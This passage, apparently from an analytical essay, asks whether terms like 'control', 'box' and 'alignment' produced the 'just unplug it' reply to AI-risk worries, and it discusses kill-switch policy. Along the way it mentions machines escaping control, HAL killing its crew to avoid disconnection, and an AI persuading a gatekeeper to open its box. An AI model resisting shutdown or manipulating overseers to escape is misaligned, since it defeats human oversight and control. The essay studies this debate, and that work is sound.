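The dates show that "box" and "containment" did not start the retort, but they are less conclusive about "control". Wiener's 1960 article already discussed machines escaping their maker's "completely effective control". Turing spoke of keeping machines "in a subservient position", a phrase that Russell (2017), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, put on a slide about the possible downside of superintelligence. So the idea of owners keeping a machine subservient was there from the start, before the later technical terms.

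The dates also don't rule out that the later words helped spread an existing idea.

### Were the sceptics answering these words?

If the vocabulary misled people, we would expect some of them to have used it or to have been responding to a text that did. Davis is the clearest example of a critic who had seen it, because he was reviewing Bostrom's book when he proposed an off switch that the machine could not block. But he does not seem to have misread the control problem, since he allowed for a machine that resists.

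Obama's interviewer mentioned Bostrom, but Obama's remark about the power cord had nothing to do with a box. Nye, according to IEET's summary, was talking about robots that want to kill us. Trump imagined saying "I really don't like that robot". Omohundro's roboticists were standing next to a physical robot with a plug when they told nervous visitors that they could always unplug it.

Russell seems to have expected his readers to think of films. In a 2019 New York Times article, which The Lowdown Blog (2019) reprints in part, he began by setting aside "the science-fiction plot that preoccupies Hollywood", in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and decides to hate people. He saw no need to warn them against taking "control" or "containment" too literally.

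These few remarks are weak evidence against the charge. Most of them are short and informal, and people don't usually say where they got an idea. Someone could pick up the idea of a boxed machine from a headline and later talk about a robot. The famous remarks may also differ from the conversations among AI researchers in which Russell had often heard the retort.

### Did the retort fade when the word changed?

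The change from "control" to "alignment" offers another way to check whether the wording invited the misreadings, because it happened within a few years. According to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, "AI alignment" goes back to "the value alignment problem" in an essay Russell wrote in November 2014. Researchers at MIRI adopted the term, and it spread in 2018 with a popular newsletter and a new online forum. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in October 2020.

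The researcher Paul Christiano had a blog called AI Control until 2017. He recalls in *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* that he switched to "alignment" at the suggestion of MIRI's Rob Bensinger and others. They had proposed the word as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem", so only the label was meant to change. The glossary entry *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* reports that "control problem" is now the less common term.

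There is some evidence that the unplug retort doesn't depend on the older name, "control". If it did, the retort should have become rarer after about 2020. But in September 2026 Trump was assuring people that "we'll have a little gear", and Hall reported that the idea of a kill switch kept coming up.

The talk about switches in 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks that the retort is still common, partly because much of it came from people who were worried, such as the supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act. The idea of a switch returned that summer, mainly without the reassurance that AI could simply be unplugged. Trump's remark did offer that reassurance, but one example doesn't establish a trend. Russell's impression that the retort was perhaps the most common reply among researchers dates from 2019, and judging whether it has faded would take a comparable count from recent years.

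The word "control" also stayed in use. Russell put "the Problem of Control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still discusses "loss of control" and AI systems that might "undermine control". It uses the word broadly. To undermine control, an AI system would need both the ability to do so and a tendency to use that ability against people's intentions, and a person might also instruct it to do so. Most of the public probably learned about the subject from news reports, which still used the word "control" after specialists had changed their vocabulary.

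The newer term, "alignment", has caused confusion too. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* argues that people merge two different tasks under it: making an AI do what its owner intends, whether good or bad, and choosing goals that would lead to the best results. A commenter on *The problem with the word alignment* thinks that avoiding an AI takeover doesn't fit the intuitive meaning of "alignment", and prefers the deliberately clumsy "AInotkilleveryoneism". The same commenter likes that "the control problem" includes value alignment. A lecturer at Smith College, replying in the LessWrong discussion, prefers "AI safety" when teaching undergraduates because newcomers find it far clearer. Renaming the field may have replaced one set of misunderstandings with another without doing much to counter the "just unplug it" retort.

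### Other reasons people think of the plug

Everyday experience is probably the strongest of the rival explanations. Almost everyone has fixed a frozen computer by turning it off, and nobody has had a computer that tried to prevent it. The retort would therefore come to mind whatever name philosophers gave the problem. Experience may also explain why AI researchers offer the retort even though they know that large systems run on many machines, since they routinely stop and restart programs.

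In science fiction, the robot has a single body and often a single weak point. But the genre's influence is mixed. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer kills most of the crew to prevent its disconnection, but the surviving astronaut then walks into its memory room and disconnects it by hand. A viewer could remember the film as a warning that a machine may resist being shut down, or as a story in which a person shuts it down anyway.

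Disbelief in superintelligence, by contrast, can make the retort seem reasonable even to someone who understands exactly what Bostrom meant. If the most capable machine you can imagine is an improved chess program, you will expect it to be no harder to stop than today's chess programs. The gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's imagined conversation understands the word "box" but doesn't believe anything could be clever enough to talk him into opening it. A better name for the problem would not change his mind, but an argument or a demonstration might.

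The explanations are compatible, and we can't tell from history alone how much each contributes. People who heard about "alignment" in 2024 had also used chatbots and read about AI agents, and they differed in many other ways from people who heard about "control" in 2014. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers could give randomly chosen people the same one-page account of the problem, calling it the control problem for half of them and the alignment problem for the rest, and then ask what should be done. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second suggested switching the machine off, about 300 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Researchers could also compare a group that reads about a "boxed" AI with one that reads about an AI service running in many data centres. This second comparison seems more likely to produce a large effect, because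 it changes what people picture as well as what they call it.

### Baker's complaint about the switch

"Switch" and "plug" are metaphors too, though critics of the vocabulary usually look at the words of people who fear superintelligence. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall in September 2026 that AI involves a "complex ecosystem and web of interconnected technologies". Baker called it "reductive" to boil this down to a single kill switch, and said the same of a "slowdown".

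Mark Nitzberg told Hall that the picture comes from factories, where one big switch shuts off all the machines. For AI, he said, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". Eran Kahana preferred to speak of "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop an AI system, isolate it or reduce its functions safely.

Baker's criticism applies to the unplug retort at least as well as it does to "box" and "containment". Anyone who talks about "the plug" assumes that there is one and that whoever holds it can stop everything at once, and so assumes that the access condition is met. The criticism is less convincing for a system that runs only on a company's own servers.

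The metaphor can also help, because it gives legislators and voters a short name for a complicated set of duties. The title of the AI Kill Switch Act refers to a single switch, though its text requires several ways of stopping a system.
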